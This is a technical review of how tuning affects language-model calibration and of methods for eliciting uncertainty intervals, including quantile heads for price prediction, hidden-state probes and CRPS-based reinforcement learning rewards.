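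### Instruction tuning or preference tuning

An early attempt to separate the effects of instruction tuning and preference tuning found that instruction tuning did nearly all the harm to calibration. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) tuned LLaMA-7B and measured calibration error during training. Instruction tuning generally increased the error, and more passes over the data usually increased it further. Alpaca, a dataset that a GPT model generated from 175 seed tasks, did more harm than a more varied dataset written by volunteers. Applying RLHF to the Alpaca-tuned model hardly changed its calibration.

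This is weak evidence that RLHF is harmless. Zhu and colleagues ran RLHF with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. They had already found that LoRA protects calibration during instruction tuning, so it may have done the same during RLHF. Their preference data came from GPT-4's rankings instead of human ones, and the model was poorly calibrated before RLHF began.

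*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports nearly the opposite. It compares copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct trained on the same data, one on correct answers in the style of instruction tuning and others with DPO or reinforcement learning. The first copy was well calibrated, while DPO and reinforcement learning made calibration worse. The DPO data paired each correct answer with a wrong or empty one, so human taste did not affect the result.

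The two studies disagree less than they seem to about instruction tuning. Both used the logarithmic score as the training loss, which rewards honest probabilities for the kind of text in the training data. *Know When You're Wrong* trained and tested the model on the same kinds of questions, so honest probabilities carried over from training to the test. Zhu and colleagues trained on general assistant replies but tested on exam questions and encyclopedia text. Repeated passes over a small dataset can also teach a model to reproduce particular replies with too much certainty.

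Calibration error alone can mislead. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) compares Llama-3.1-70B with a Nemotron version that Nvidia trained further with RLHF, and measures confidence by agreement among 16 sampled answers. The Nemotron version had a lower calibration error (0.325 against 0.365) but also a lower AUROC (0.498 against 0.591). Its confidence was closer to its accuracy on average, but no longer helped to tell right answers from wrong ones. The equivalent failure for intervals would be to give every question an interval of the same width.

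The comparison used only 200 questions, so the standard error of the AUROC difference is around 0.06 and the drop could be due to chance. The starting model also seems to have been instruction-tuned already, since its scores match those that Matta and colleagues list elsewhere for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. If so, the comparison shows the effect of additional RLHF rather than tuning as a whole.

The evidence against instruction tuning on general assistant data is strong. The evidence against preference tuning comes mostly from DPO, which widened the sampling error in OLMo-2 and made confidence estimates worse in *Know When You're Wrong*. There is little evidence on RLHF with a separate reward model, and it is mixed.

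### A reward for single answers

Reinforcement learning would reduce sample spread because a model earns the most reward on average by always giving the answer with the highest expected reward. Suppose a model believes that the right exponent is 13 with a probability of 50%, 12 with 30% and 14 with 20%, and that these beliefs are well calibrated over many similar questions. Each right answer earns one point. If the model samples in proportion to its beliefs, it earns 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38 points on average. If it always answers 13, it earns 0.5. The expected reward is a weighted average of what the individual answers earn, so it is highest when all the weight is on the best one. A reward based on squared error also reduces spread.

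Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which keeps the tuned model from putting all its probability on one answer. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's expected reward, and rescales the results to sum to one. With β = 0.1, the calibrated probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% become 91%, 7% and 2%. These are far too certain, even though the reward in this example contains no error and doesn't favor confident language.

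DPO can have a similar effect through its loss, which depends on the margin by which training has raised the preferred reply's probability relative to the rejected one's. The loss keeps falling as this margin grows, however large it gets. Huang and colleagues tested a version of DPO that limits the margin when the model is uncertain. After several passes over the data, Mistral-7B trained this way made up to 35% fewer mistakes in which it was nearly certain of its answer than it did with ordinary DPO. This supports the idea that unlimited margins contribute to overconfidence, although most of these mistakes remained.

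These arguments explain why a model would repeat one answer, but not why it would write a narrow interval, because a model that always answers 13 isn't penalized for stating [11, 15] when someone asks for a range. For stated intervals to shrink, training has to reward narrow ranges or confident language more directly.

### What raters prefer

Human raters may provide that reward. The psychologists Yaniv and Foster argued in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995) that people judge an estimate by how informative it is as well as by its accuracy. In one example, people compared two estimates of annual US federal spending on education, $18 to $20 billion and $20 to $40 billion. The true figure was $22.5 billion. Most people preferred the first estimate, although only the second contained the true figure.

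Whether the raters were wrong to prefer the narrow range depends on the confidence level. If both ranges are 90% intervals, the wide one has a much better interval score, 20 against 2 + 20 × 2.5 = 52 for the narrow one. If they are 50% intervals, the penalty factor is 4 and the narrow one scores better, 12 against 20. The scores are equal at a level of about 72%. The raters' preference is therefore reasonable for a rough range with no stated level, but it would train a model to give poor 90% intervals.

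People who rate a model's replies often don't know the true answer, so they can tell which of two intervals is narrower but not which one misses. Even a rater who knows the answer can't judge coverage from one outcome.

Reward models can have a similar bias. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* cites Leng and colleagues (2025), who found that reward models often give higher scores to replies that express high confidence, whether or not they are correct, and that this trains the language model to be overconfident. Reward models may give narrow intervals higher scores for the same reason, but this finding about expressed confidence doesn't show that they do.

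Raters might also prefer wider intervals, because a wide interval is less likely to be wrong and developers often write guidelines that reward admitting ignorance. So raters' preferences could plausibly lead to narrower intervals, but we can't conclude from those preferences alone that intervals do narrow.

### What base models cannot do

Even if tuning makes intervals narrower, an untuned model may not be the better forecaster. Many base models do not reliably give a confidence level or a range when asked, and the numbers they do give may be uninformative.

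*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* also tested stated percentages. The researchers showed each model the four options of a question in turn and asked how likely each was to be correct. The average calibration error was 0.39 for base models, 0.55 for tuned models without the template and 0.61 with it. Tuning made the percentages worse, but the base models' were already very poor. One option in four is correct, so a model that gave every option 64% would also have an error of 0.39, while one that gave every option 25% would have an error of zero.

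The direction of the effect can depend on how the researcher asks for a probability. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024) used prediction tasks based on US census data, such as whether a person's income exceeds a threshold. When the models answered in multiple-choice format and the researchers read off the token probabilities, base models were underconfident and tuned models were overconfident. When the models stated the probability as a number, base models were more overconfident than tuned models, which were overconfident about as often as they were underconfident. Writing a number is closer to stating an interval than choosing a letter is, so findings about token probabilities may not apply to stated intervals.

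Tuning can also make models more likely to decline questions they cannot answer. In *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked models questions that rest on false premises or concern things that do not exist. The base versions of Llama-2 and Mistral-7B declined 7% to 8% of these questions, while the tuned versions declined 25% to 54%. Some of the increase was indiscriminate caution, since Mistral's refusal rate on answerable questions also rose, from 6% to 18%. But the rate rose much more on unanswerable questions, so the tuned model could distinguish the two to some extent.

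### Forecasts of number series

The studies closest to a direct test have models continue a series of numbers. A base model can do this without following instructions, and many sampled continuations form a forecast distribution. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues introduced the method in *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters* (2023). They found that chat versions of models tended to forecast worse than the base versions. GPT-4 also did worse than the older GPT-3. They attributed this partly to how GPT-4 splits numbers into tokens and partly to poor calibration, probably caused by RLHF. They could not separate these causes because OpenAI had not released GPT-4's base model.

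Merrill and colleagues made a cleaner comparison between the base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1 at 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. All four models continued the same 100 simulated epidemics and 100 series with linear growth. On epidemics that an intervention later cut short, tuning made the CRPS at least ten times worse in 41% of the series for the smaller model and 63% for the larger. Tuning did not worsen the CRPS that much on any of the series with steady linear growth.

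This shows that tuning can make numerical forecasts much worse, but it doesn't show that the forecasts became narrower, because the CRPS also gets worse when a distribution is in the wrong place. If the tuned models overshot the growth, as capable models did in the study's other tests, their ranges could have been wider than the base models'. The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of the different tuning stages.

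### An experiment with matched checkpoints

There seem to be no published measurements of how the width of stated intervals changes from one training stage to the next, but the models needed for such a study are public. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) studied stated confidence in OLMo-2 and Tulu 3, a tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, using checkpoints from after instruction tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. A researcher could prompt these checkpoints and the base models for intervals.

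The questions could be subgroup statistics like those in OpenEstimate, because a program can generate a thousand or more of them. Each checkpoint would give a median and intervals at the 50%, 80%, 90% and 95% levels. Testing several levels would show whether a checkpoint adjusts its intervals to the requested confidence level or gives the same range regardless.

Base models would need worked examples to produce intervals, and every checkpoint should get the same ones. The examples could influence the widths, so the researcher should use several sets, some with wide intervals and some with narrow ones. The tuned checkpoints should answer both with and without their chat template, since Huang and colleagues' results show how much the template can matter. The study should report how often each checkpoint fails to give a valid interval, because silently dropping those questions would make a base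 model that answers only the easy ones look better than it is.

The best measure of a change in interval width is the change in its logarithm on each question, which avoids the distortion in the relative widths that Qin and Andriushchenko used. If the change in log width between two checkpoints has a standard deviation of 1, then 1,000 questions are enough to detect a change of about 6%.

A change in interval width does not by itself show a change in honesty, because tuning may also make the estimates more accurate. If preference tuning makes the intervals 20% narrower and the errors 20% smaller, coverage stays the same and the narrower intervals are an improvement. If the errors do not shrink, the new intervals must be widened by 25% to restore the old coverage. The main result should therefore be the factor by which each checkpoint's intervals must be widened to reach their nominal coverage.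 Sampling 50 single-number answers per question and recording their token probabilities would show whether the spread of the answers and the model's confidence in them change at the same training stage as the stated intervals.

Public checkpoints can show when a change happens but not why, since each stage adds more training as well as a different objective. To isolate the effect of preference tuning, a researcher could train one copy of the instruction-tuned checkpoint with DPO and another on only the preferred replies, for the same number of steps. If the intervals narrow only in the first copy, the preference objective is responsible. A third copy could be trained with DPO on only the pairs whose replies give equally wide ranges and sound equally confident. If its intervals stay as wide as before, the likely cause is that raters prefer precise answers, and developers could address it by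 changing the preference data. If they still narrow, the cause is the objective itself.

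## Pinball loss on a model's internal states: price prediction and number probes

A program can get an interval from a language model without prompting the model to write one. For each token in a text, the model computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Its output layer turns the latest hidden state into probabilities for the next token. A researcher can attach a different layer to the hidden state and train it with the pinball loss to output quantiles.

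What these quantiles mean depends on the numbers the loss compares them with. *Quantile Regression with Large Language Models for Price Prediction* (Vedula, Dhyani et al., 2025) uses the actual prices of products, cars and boats. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) uses a model's own sampled answers.

### Two hundred quantiles of a price

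Vedula and colleagues replaced the output layer of Mistral-7B with one that has an output for each of 200 evenly spaced quantile levels. The model reads a listing's title, description and other details, and the new layer uses the hidden state at the last token as a summary of them. They trained the layer together with the model, using LoRA to adapt the model's weights. They took the logarithm of every price so that a 10% error counts the same for a cheap item as for an expensive one.

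Each training item has only one price, so the model learns the spread from listings with similar descriptions but different prices. If similar descriptions of tents come with prices from $40 to $80, the loss is lowest when the predicted quantiles cover that range. The average pinball loss over 200 evenly spaced quantile levels is close to half the CRPS, so training rewards accuracy across the whole distribution. Performance improved as the number of levels rose from 10 to about 200, then plateaued.

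The pinball loss has a kink where the guess equals the true price, which can make training less stable. Vedula and colleagues rewrote the loss as

τ(y − q) + max(0, q − y),

which is the same function, and replaced the second term with the smooth curve α log(1 + e^((q − y)/α)), with α = 0.01. (The published formula multiplies this term by α once more. This must be a slip, because it would let almost all the quantiles grow without limit.) The best guess under the smooth loss is the quantile of the log price plus a little random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.018. The smoothing therefore blurs prices by about 2%, which makes the intervals very slightly too wide.

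The training sets contained 500,000 Amazon products, 350,000 used cars from Craigslist and 8,000 boats. Some listings had absurd prices, such as $1 for a 2015 Mercedes, so Vedula and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to filter out listings with unreasonable prices. The filter removed about 16% of the Amazon listings, 3% of the cars and 10% of the boats, from both the training and test sets. Human reviewers checked 341 of the Amazon decisions and found only two prices that had been wrongly rejected. The filter therefore seems to have removed mostly real errors, but the results apply only to listings with plausible prices, and intervals for raw listings would miss more often.

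### The median as a single estimate

Vedula and colleagues used the median of each predicted distribution as a point estimate and compared it with the output of a Mistral-7B model they trained to give a single price. The median was off by an average of 16.9% for Amazon products, compared with 20.8% for the single price. The errors were 6.3% and 9.8% for cars, and 21.2% and 24.0% for boats. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given 512 example products in its prompt but no special training, was off by 38.5% on the Amazon products.

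Vedula and colleagues argue that learning the other quantiles helps the model predict the median. Their experiment doesn't isolate that effect, because the single-price version used squared error, which targets the mean and gives outliers more weight. A fairer comparison would train a single output with pinball loss at τ = 0.5.

The result for cars may also overstate the model's accuracy. The error fell only from 27.1% with 1,000 training listings to 19.1% with 100,000, then dropped to 6.3% with 350,000. Near-duplicate listings could explain the sudden drop, since a dealer may post the same car in several regions, and a larger training set is more likely to contain a copy of a test listing. Vedula and colleagues don't describe a check for this. However, duplicates should also have helped a method that looks up similar listings, and that method did poorly on cars.

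### Calibration and width

The lookup method finds listings with similar text and uses the distribution of their prices as its forecast. It is a useful baseline for the predicted distributions.

| Dataset | Method | Calibration error | CRPS skill | Width of 95% interval, relative to price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon products | Mistral-7B | 0.042 | 0.75 | 92% |
| Amazon products | Similar listings | 0.010 | 0.42 | 612% |
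| Used cars | Mistral-7B | 0.054 | 0.92 | 20% |
| Used cars | Similar listings | 0.022 | 0.62 | 264% |
| Boats | Mistral-7B | 0.076 | 0.73 | 128% |
| Boats | Similar listings | 0.025 | 0.39 | 787% |
| Boats | Phi-3B | 0.453 | 0.21 | 68% |

Calibration error here is the average gap between each quantile level and the share of prices below the predicted quantile. CRPS skill is the fraction by which a method's CRPS is lower than that of a baseline that predicts the overall distribution of training prices for every item.

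The intervals from similar listings were better calibrated than Mistral-7B's on all three datasets, but far too wide to be useful. Mistral-7B had much better CRPS skill, which accounts for both calibration and interval width. Phi-3B, a smaller model with the same kind of layer, had the narrowest intervals on boats, but its predictions were on average 73% below the true price, and its calibration error was close to the maximum of 0.5.

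Vedula and colleagues don't report how often a 95% interval contains the price, and we can't work it out from the calibration error. If prices follow a bell curve, an error of 0.042 could mean that the intervals are too narrow and cover 87% of prices, or too wide and cover 99%. It could also mean all the quantiles are slightly too high or too low, in which case coverage would still be about 95%.

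The ratio of interval width to average error gives a rough indication of whether the intervals are wide enough. For calibrated normal distributions, a 95% interval is about 4.9 times as wide as the average error of the predicted median. The ratio was 5.5 for Amazon products and 6.0 for boats, so these intervals show no sign of being too narrow. For cars it was only 3.2, which suggests coverage of about 80%, although a few very large errors could also lower the ratio.

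Narrow intervals would fit the warning from Chung and colleagues that flexible models can lower their pinball loss while becoming less calibrated. One remedy they tested is training on the interval score at all levels, which gives the outer quantiles more weight. This gave wider intervals than equal weights on all eight standard datasets and a lower calibration error on seven. Split conformal prediction is another option, and a company with hundreds of thousands of known prices can easily set some aside for it.

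### Separate tokens, and a loss that hides uncertainty

All 200 outputs in the price model read the same hidden state, so one list of numbers has to hold everything the model has inferred about the distribution. In *Text-to-Distribution Prediction with Quantile Tokens and Neighbor Context*, Zhu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this bottleneck by adding 99 special tokens after the text, one for each percentile. Each percentile then has its own hidden state, which can use different parts of the listing. They also included eight similar listings and their price distributions in the input.

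The main test used Airbnb listings, each with at least four recorded prices from different months. With the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, the special tokens reduced the average width of the 90% intervals from 11.8% of the median price to 5.1%. The predicted percentiles were off by about 27% on average, so an interval that extends less than 3% either side of the estimate will usually miss the actual price. Zhu and colleagues present the narrower intervals as an improvement but do not report their coverage.

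The intervals are so narrow because of the loss. In the main experiments, Zhu and colleagues replaced the pinball loss with the absolute difference between each predicted percentile and the same percentile of the listing's own recorded prices. Suppose three flats have almost identical descriptions but cost about $100, $150 and $200, and each price varies by a few dollars from month to month. This loss is lowest for an interval a few dollars wide around $150, which misses two of the three flats. The interval reflects how much one flat's price changes over the year, not the model's uncertainty about which price level applies.

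When Zhu and colleagues used the pinball loss, the 95% intervals were about 150% of the median price wide, compared with 3.6% under the other loss. They call the wide intervals impractical, but an average error of about 33% implies a width of roughly 160% if prices follow a bell curve. The pinball version also had better CRPS skill (0.53 against 0.47). The wide intervals therefore better reflect the uncertainty about what a particular flat costs.

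The special tokens may still be useful. They raised CRPS skill from 0.30 to 0.34 on a second task, predicting how long a Stack Overflow question waits for an answer. On Airbnb prices, they left CRPS skill unchanged for the 4-billion-parameter model and lowered it slightly for the 8-billion-parameter one.

### Quantile crossing

A layer with many outputs can predict a 90th percentile that is lower than its 80th, which is called quantile crossing. This is impossible for a real distribution, but the pinball loss doesn't prevent it because it scores each level separately. Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon (2007), in *Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing*, attribute crossing to either random error in the estimates or a model too simple to fit the true quantiles. Crossing is most likely between neighbouring levels, whose true values are close together. According to Chang (2025),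 in *A PyTorch Framework for Scalable Non-Crossing Quantile Regression*, fitting 100 quantiles separately can make at least one neighbouring pair cross in more than 80% of cases.

One remedy for crossing quantiles is to add a penalty to the loss, but *Deep Non-Crossing Quantiles through the Partial Derivative* (2022) notes that some may still cross. Vedula and colleagues describe a layer that prevents crossing by predicting the lowest quantile and the gaps between neighbouring quantiles, which it forces to be zero or positive. Adding the gaps one by one to the lowest quantile gives the rest in order.

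The simplest remedy is to sort the predictions. Suppose the true quantiles at two levels are 10 and 12, and the model predicts 13 and 9, so each prediction is off by 3. After sorting, the predictions are 9 and 13, and each is off by 1. Chernozhukov and colleagues prove that sorting brings a crossed quantile curve closer to the true one.

Sorting also did well in a simulation by Chang, where its typical error was 1.12, compared with 3.56 for a method that fits all the quantiles together and keeps them from crossing. Zhu and colleagues compared sorting with adding up gaps on the Airbnb data and found them about equally accurate. Adding up gaps gave slightly better CRPS skill and doubled the width of the 95% intervals. The extra width was probably an improvement, since the intervals in that experiment were far too narrow.

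### Reading the spread of a model's answers

Piskorz and colleagues left the language model unchanged and trained a probe, a small separate network that predicts something from the model's hidden states. Their main model was Llama-2-7B, and its task was to continue a series of 3 to 40 numbers. The usual way to estimate the spread of its forecasts is to sample many continuations. They asked whether the hidden states contain enough information to predict that spread before the model writes any digits.

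For each series, they joined the hidden states of the last eight layers at the final token into a 32,768-number input for the probe. They sampled 100 continuations from the model and used them to train the probe with the pinball loss. The probe predicts quantiles at levels 0.025, 0.05, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.95 and 0.975, which give the median and the 50%, 90% and 95% intervals. The sampling left out the least likely tokens at each step, so the quantiles describe a slightly narrower distribution than the model's full one.

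The values in the series ranged from below 1 to near 10,000, so the largest would dominate an ordinary loss. The probe therefore predicts each quantile in two parts. A classifier predicts the order of magnitude, and a second network predicts the value divided by that power of ten. For 4,370, the order of magnitude is 3 and the scaled value is 4.37. In a simpler test, where the probe predicted only the median of the samples, this split reduced the squared error by 42% compared with an ordinary network.

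On synthetic series such as noisy sine waves, the probe's 90% intervals contained 90.5% to 91.3% of the model's samples, depending on the scale of the data. The 50% intervals contained 48% to 53%, and the 95% intervals contained 95% to 96%. Results for Llama-3-8B were similar, while the 90% intervals for Phi-3.5-mini contained 87% to 89%.

Individual series had large errors that don't show up in these averages. For series with values between −1 and 1, the predicted medians were off by 0.05 on average, but the predicted 5% and 95% quantiles were off by 0.40. Some of this is noise in the target, because the 5% quantile of 100 samples depends on the few lowest answers. Even so, many of the intervals must have been much wider or narrower than the spread of the samples.

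The probe is also much faster than sampling. It took 0.034 seconds on one graphics processor, including computing the hidden states, whereas drawing 100 samples took 3.28 seconds.

### Coverage of samples is not coverage of the truth

The coverage figures for the probe measure how often its intervals contain the model's answers, not the true next value. Suppose a model that is asked repeatedly for the price of a car answers between $9,000 and $11,000, while similar cars sell for $10,000 to $16,000. A perfect probe of the samples would give $9,000 to $11,000 and get a perfect coverage score. A layer trained on real prices, like the one in the price study, would learn to give $10,000 to $16,000.

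Piskorz and colleagues compared only the probe's point estimates with the true next values. The probe's median had a squared error of 0.0561, almost the same as the 0.0553 for the median of the model's samples. They don't report how many of the true values fell inside the 90% intervals, though they had the data to count them.

The results don't prove that the model has settled on a distribution before it starts to write, either. The hidden states also contain information about the input series, and a noisy series is likely to lead to widely spread answers, so the probe could have learned to estimate the spread from the series. Training the same network on the raw numbers instead of the hidden states would test this, but Piskorz and colleagues compared the probe only with much simpler baselines, such as the average of the series.

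### Unfamiliar data

The probe's calibration got worse when the data differed from its training data. Piskorz and colleagues tested it on about 45,000 real sequences from 31 datasets on subjects such as births and air passengers. The table shows how many of the model's samples the 90% intervals contained.

| What the probe was trained on | Coverage of the model's samples |
|---|---|
| Other sequences from the same datasets | 88.5% |
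| Different real datasets | 82.1% |
| Synthetic series only | 67.7% |

Differences in scale are probably part of the reason. Some samples for the real series were as large as 10¹³, but the synthetic training data stopped at 10,000, so the probe's classifier had no category for such large numbers. A probe trained on a wider range might do better, but it would still work for only one language model and require access to the hidden states, which most commercial providers don't offer.

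The price layer has a similar limitation. Vedula and colleagues trained a separate model for each market and didn't test whether a model trained on cars could price boats. If the market changes, the layer needs new price data, whereas a probe of the model's answers needs only new samples of those answers.

### Training a frozen model's probe on the truth

A third option combines the two approaches by training a small network on frozen hidden states to predict real outcomes. One baseline in the price study came close to this by applying the pinball loss to text embeddings (fixed numerical summaries of the listings) from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The results were very poor, with a CRPS skill of 0.03 and an average error of 78% on Amazon products.

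The quantile network was probably badly trained, so this result does not show that frozen representations lack the necessary information. The lookup of similar listings used the same embeddings and reached a CRPS skill of 0.42, and a simple linear model had an average error of 59%. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) applies the same idea to mathematics. It uses a linear layer that reads the hidden states of a reward model, which scores each step of a solution, and predicts 11 quantiles of the chance that a partly finished solution will succeed.

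### From hidden states to written answers

Neither study teaches a model to state an interval in words. The price model can no longer write text, because the quantile layer replaced its output layer. The probe does not change the model's replies, and Piskorz and colleagues did not ask the models to state intervals for comparison. A chatbot could call either system as a tool and quote its interval, but that would not improve the intervals the chatbot states on its own.

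A model's hidden states can contain information that its answers don't reflect. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked seven models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to pick the larger of two numbers, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. The models answered correctly 50% to 70% of the time, while a linear probe of their hidden states was correct 94% to 99% of the time. Training the models on such questions raised their average accuracy from 57% to 92%, and adding the probe's loss to the training raised it to 95%. Because these questions involve exact numbers that appear in the prompt, the results don't show that hidden states also contain better uncertainty intervals than models state. But they suggest that one could train a model's hidden states and its written intervals together.

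Quantiles that a model writes as text can already score close to those from a dedicated layer. Zhu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 eight similar Stack Overflow questions and asked it to write nine percentiles of the waiting time. Without training on the task, it reached a CRPS skill of 0.33, compared with 0.30 for the trained quantile layer and 0.34 for the special tokens. However, its upper percentiles were much less accurate than those of the trained models.

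## Rewarding a set of sampled answers: distribution-aware reinforcement learning

Developers who want a model to keep writing text can train its answers, rather than a quantile layer, so that the variation among repeated answers reflects the model's uncertainty. Park, Chae and colleagues (2026) tried this with reinforcement learning in *Distribution-Aware Reward*. They sample several rollouts for the same input, score the resulting numbers together as one forecast distribution, and reward each rollout for what it adds to the set.

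### Why a squared-error reward removes the spread

The usual reward for a numerical answer is its squared error with the sign reversed. Suppose a model's answers X to a question have a mean of m, and the true value Y has a mean of μ given everything the question reveals. Sampling adds randomness that has nothing to do with the truth, so the expected squared error splits into three parts:

E(X − Y)² = (m − μ)² + Var(X) + Var(Y).

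Training can't change Var(Y), the uncertainty about the true answer. Training can reduce the first part by moving the sampled answers towards μ, and the second by making them all the same. The best policy is therefore to answer μ every time, however uncertain the true answer is.

For example, suppose the truth is equally likely to be 4 or 6. A model that always answers 5 has an expected squared error of 1. A model that answers 4 and 6 equally often describes the uncertainty perfectly, but its expected squared error is 2. The CRPS ranks them the other way round, with 0.5 for the varied answers and 1 for the constant 5.

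In *Beyond Token-level Supervision*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025) applied a squared-error reward to models that write numbers digit by digit. Across 100 datasets, their better algorithm reduced the typical error from 0.548 to 0.519. But the entropy of the answers fell by more than half during training, which they warn damages the model's uncertainty estimates.

Park and colleagues found an extreme case when they used the same kind of reward to train a model to predict how much memory a program needs. The model's sampled answers for each program were practically identical, with an average standard deviation of 0.002 bytes, while the average error was about 30,000 bytes.

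### Crediting each answer for its contribution

Weather forecasters already train models on the CRPS of a set of forecasts, as the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts did in *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024). A weather model outputs continuous numbers, so the training program can calculate how a small change in each forecast would affect the score. A language model writes a number as a series of separate tokens, which can't change by small amounts. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem, but it needs a reward for each rollout, and the CRPS gives only one score for the whole set.

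Park and colleagues solve this by removing one rollout at a time. A rollout's credit is the CRPS of the other rollouts minus the CRPS of the full set. The credit is positive if the set gets worse without that rollout.

In their example, the truth is 5 and three rollouts give 3, 4 and 8. The answers are off by 2, 1 and 3, an average of 2. The average difference between two answers, including each answer paired with itself, is 20/9, and half of that is about 1.11. Subtracting this from 2 gives the set a CRPS of about 0.89. The table shows what happens when each answer is removed.

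| Answer | Squared-error reward | CRPS of the other two | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −4 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| 4 | −1 | 1.25 | 0.36 |
| 8 | −9 | 1.25 | 0.36 |

The 8 gets as much credit as the 4, despite being farther from the truth, because it is the only answer above it. The 3 gets little credit because the 4 is already below the truth. Distance still matters, since the third answer's credit would have been −0.08 if it had been 12.

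The training algorithm, GRPO, then subtracts the average reward of that input's rollouts from each rollout's reward. With this adjustment, the squared-error reward makes the 3 slightly more likely and the 8 much less likely, while the distribution-aware reward makes the 3 less likely and both the 4 and the 8 more likely.

Subtracting the score of the other rollouts does not distort training, since that score doesn't depend on the rollout receiving the credit. GRPO then divides the rewards by their standard deviation within each set, so a question on which the credits barely differ counts as much as one on which they differ greatly. Park and colleagues see this as an advantage, because it lets them use the same settings for quantities of very different size. But in an experiment by Chen and colleagues with squared-error rewards, dropping the division lowered the error from 0.563 to 0.548,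 and they suspect that the division harms calibration. The distribution-aware reward would be worth testing without it.

### Models, tasks and accuracy

For the main tests, Park and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, with 12 sampled answers per input. At test time they drew 32 answers and averaged them to get the estimate. In two tasks, each with 6,000 training examples, the model read code and predicted either how long a program for a graphics processor takes to run or how much memory a Python program needs. In the other three, it read molecules as text strings and predicted solubility in water, the energy released or absorbed when the molecule dissolves, or lipophilicity, which measures how much more readily the molecule dissolves in an oily solvent than in water.

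The new reward improved the ranking of programs. For running time, the rank correlation between predictions and true values was 0.66, compared with 0.60 for the squared-error reward and 0.61 for supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to write the correct number. For memory, the correlations were 0.96, 0.92 and 0.93. Absolute errors improved less. On the memory task, the error was 29,100 bytes, compared with 29,800 for the squared-error reward.

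Rewarding spread improves a single estimate. Park and colleagues suggest this is because errors partly cancel in the average when answers fall on both sides of the truth. The extra computation takes only 0.04% of the time for a training step because both rewards use the same 12 rollouts.

The main tests required a number without any reasoning. In a separate test on solubility, letting the model reason first raised its error from 0.73 to 1.01. That test covered one small model and one dataset, so it is weak evidence about larger reasoning models.

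### What the coverage figures measure

Averaged over the five datasets, the coverage of 90% intervals was off by 0.03 with the distribution-aware reward, 0.15 with supervised fine-tuning and 0.42 with the squared-error reward. All three figures were measured after Park and colleagues corrected the spread of the answers.

Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2021), in *Recalibration of Aleatoric and Epistemic Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging*, describe the method. It multiplies every standard deviation σ by a single factor,

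s = √( average of (error/σ)² ),

calculated on validation data. If errors are typically three times the stated standard deviation, s is about 3 and every interval becomes three times as wide. Unlike conformal prediction, this comes with no coverage guarantee.

The correction removes most of the difference between a method whose answers vary by the right amount and one whose answers vary a third as much. The remaining difference depends largely on whether the answers are more spread out on questions with larger errors. The distribution-aware reward did well on this, with a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of spread and error. Multiplying all the spreads by a constant would not change this correlation.

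The correction can't help when all the answers to a question are identical, because their spread is zero and multiplying it by any factor leaves it at zero. This probably explains the 0.42. Intervals that are too wide can miss the 90% target by at most 0.10, so the squared-error model's intervals must have remained far too narrow on some datasets even after correction.

Park and colleagues do not report coverage before the correction, but they give the average standard deviation of the raw answers in their appendix. Comparing this standard deviation with the typical error gives a rough idea of how much wider the spread should have been.

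| Task | Widening needed, squared-error reward | Widening needed, distribution-aware reward |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | 10 to 30 times | about 3 times |
| Solubility | 5.6 times | 3.4 times |
| Dissolving energy | 14 times | 7.6 times |
| Lipophilicity | 15 times | 6.1 times |

The new reward preserved much more of the spread than squared error did, but the raw answers were still far too close together. If the errors follow a bell curve and the spread is about the same on every question, uncorrected 90% intervals would have contained the true value between 17% and 45% of the time. The memory task is missing from the table because a few programs with enormous errors may dominate its average.

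Another uncorrected figure supports this. During training on running times, the share of inputs for which the truth lay between the lowest and highest of the 12 answers rose from 37.7% to 53.6% with the new reward. If the answers came from a calibrated distribution, the truth would be like a thirteenth draw and would fall within that range with probability 11/13, or about 85%.

Supervised fine-tuning kept more spread than the distribution-aware reward on four of the five datasets. The distribution-aware reward had the best CRPS on every dataset except running times. There, supervised fine-tuning had the best CRPS, 0.307 against 0.339, and its answers needed only about 1.2 times as much spread as they had. Park and colleagues point out that the order reverses when the worst 2% of examples are left out. But a narrow distribution should lose points for large misses, so leaving them out hides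 the penalty for overconfidence.

### The bias of a small sample, and the fair CRPS

Part of the narrowness comes from the score itself. With K rollouts, the standard formula averages the differences over all K² pairs, including the K pairs that compare an answer with itself, where the difference is always zero. On average, the credit for spread is therefore only (K − 1)/K of what it should be, or 11/12 with 12 rollouts.

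How much this matters can be worked out exactly. Let G(x) be the probability that the truth is at most x, let F(x) be the same probability under the model's distribution, and let c = (K − 1)/K. The expected score is the integral over x of

F(1 − G) + G(1 − F) − cF(1 − F).

Setting the derivative with respect to F to zero gives

F = ½ + (G − ½)/c,

with F held between 0 and 1. This is the true distribution with a share of 1/(2K) cut off at each end. With 12 rollouts, the best strategy is never to give answers from the lowest or highest 4.2% of the true distribution. A 90% interval from such answers contains the truth with a probability of 0.9 × 11/12, or 82.5%.

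GRPO makes this slightly worse. All 12 rollouts share the full set's score, so subtracting their average reward cancels it. That leaves only the scores of the sets of 11, and the expected coverage becomes 0.9 × 10/11, about 82%.

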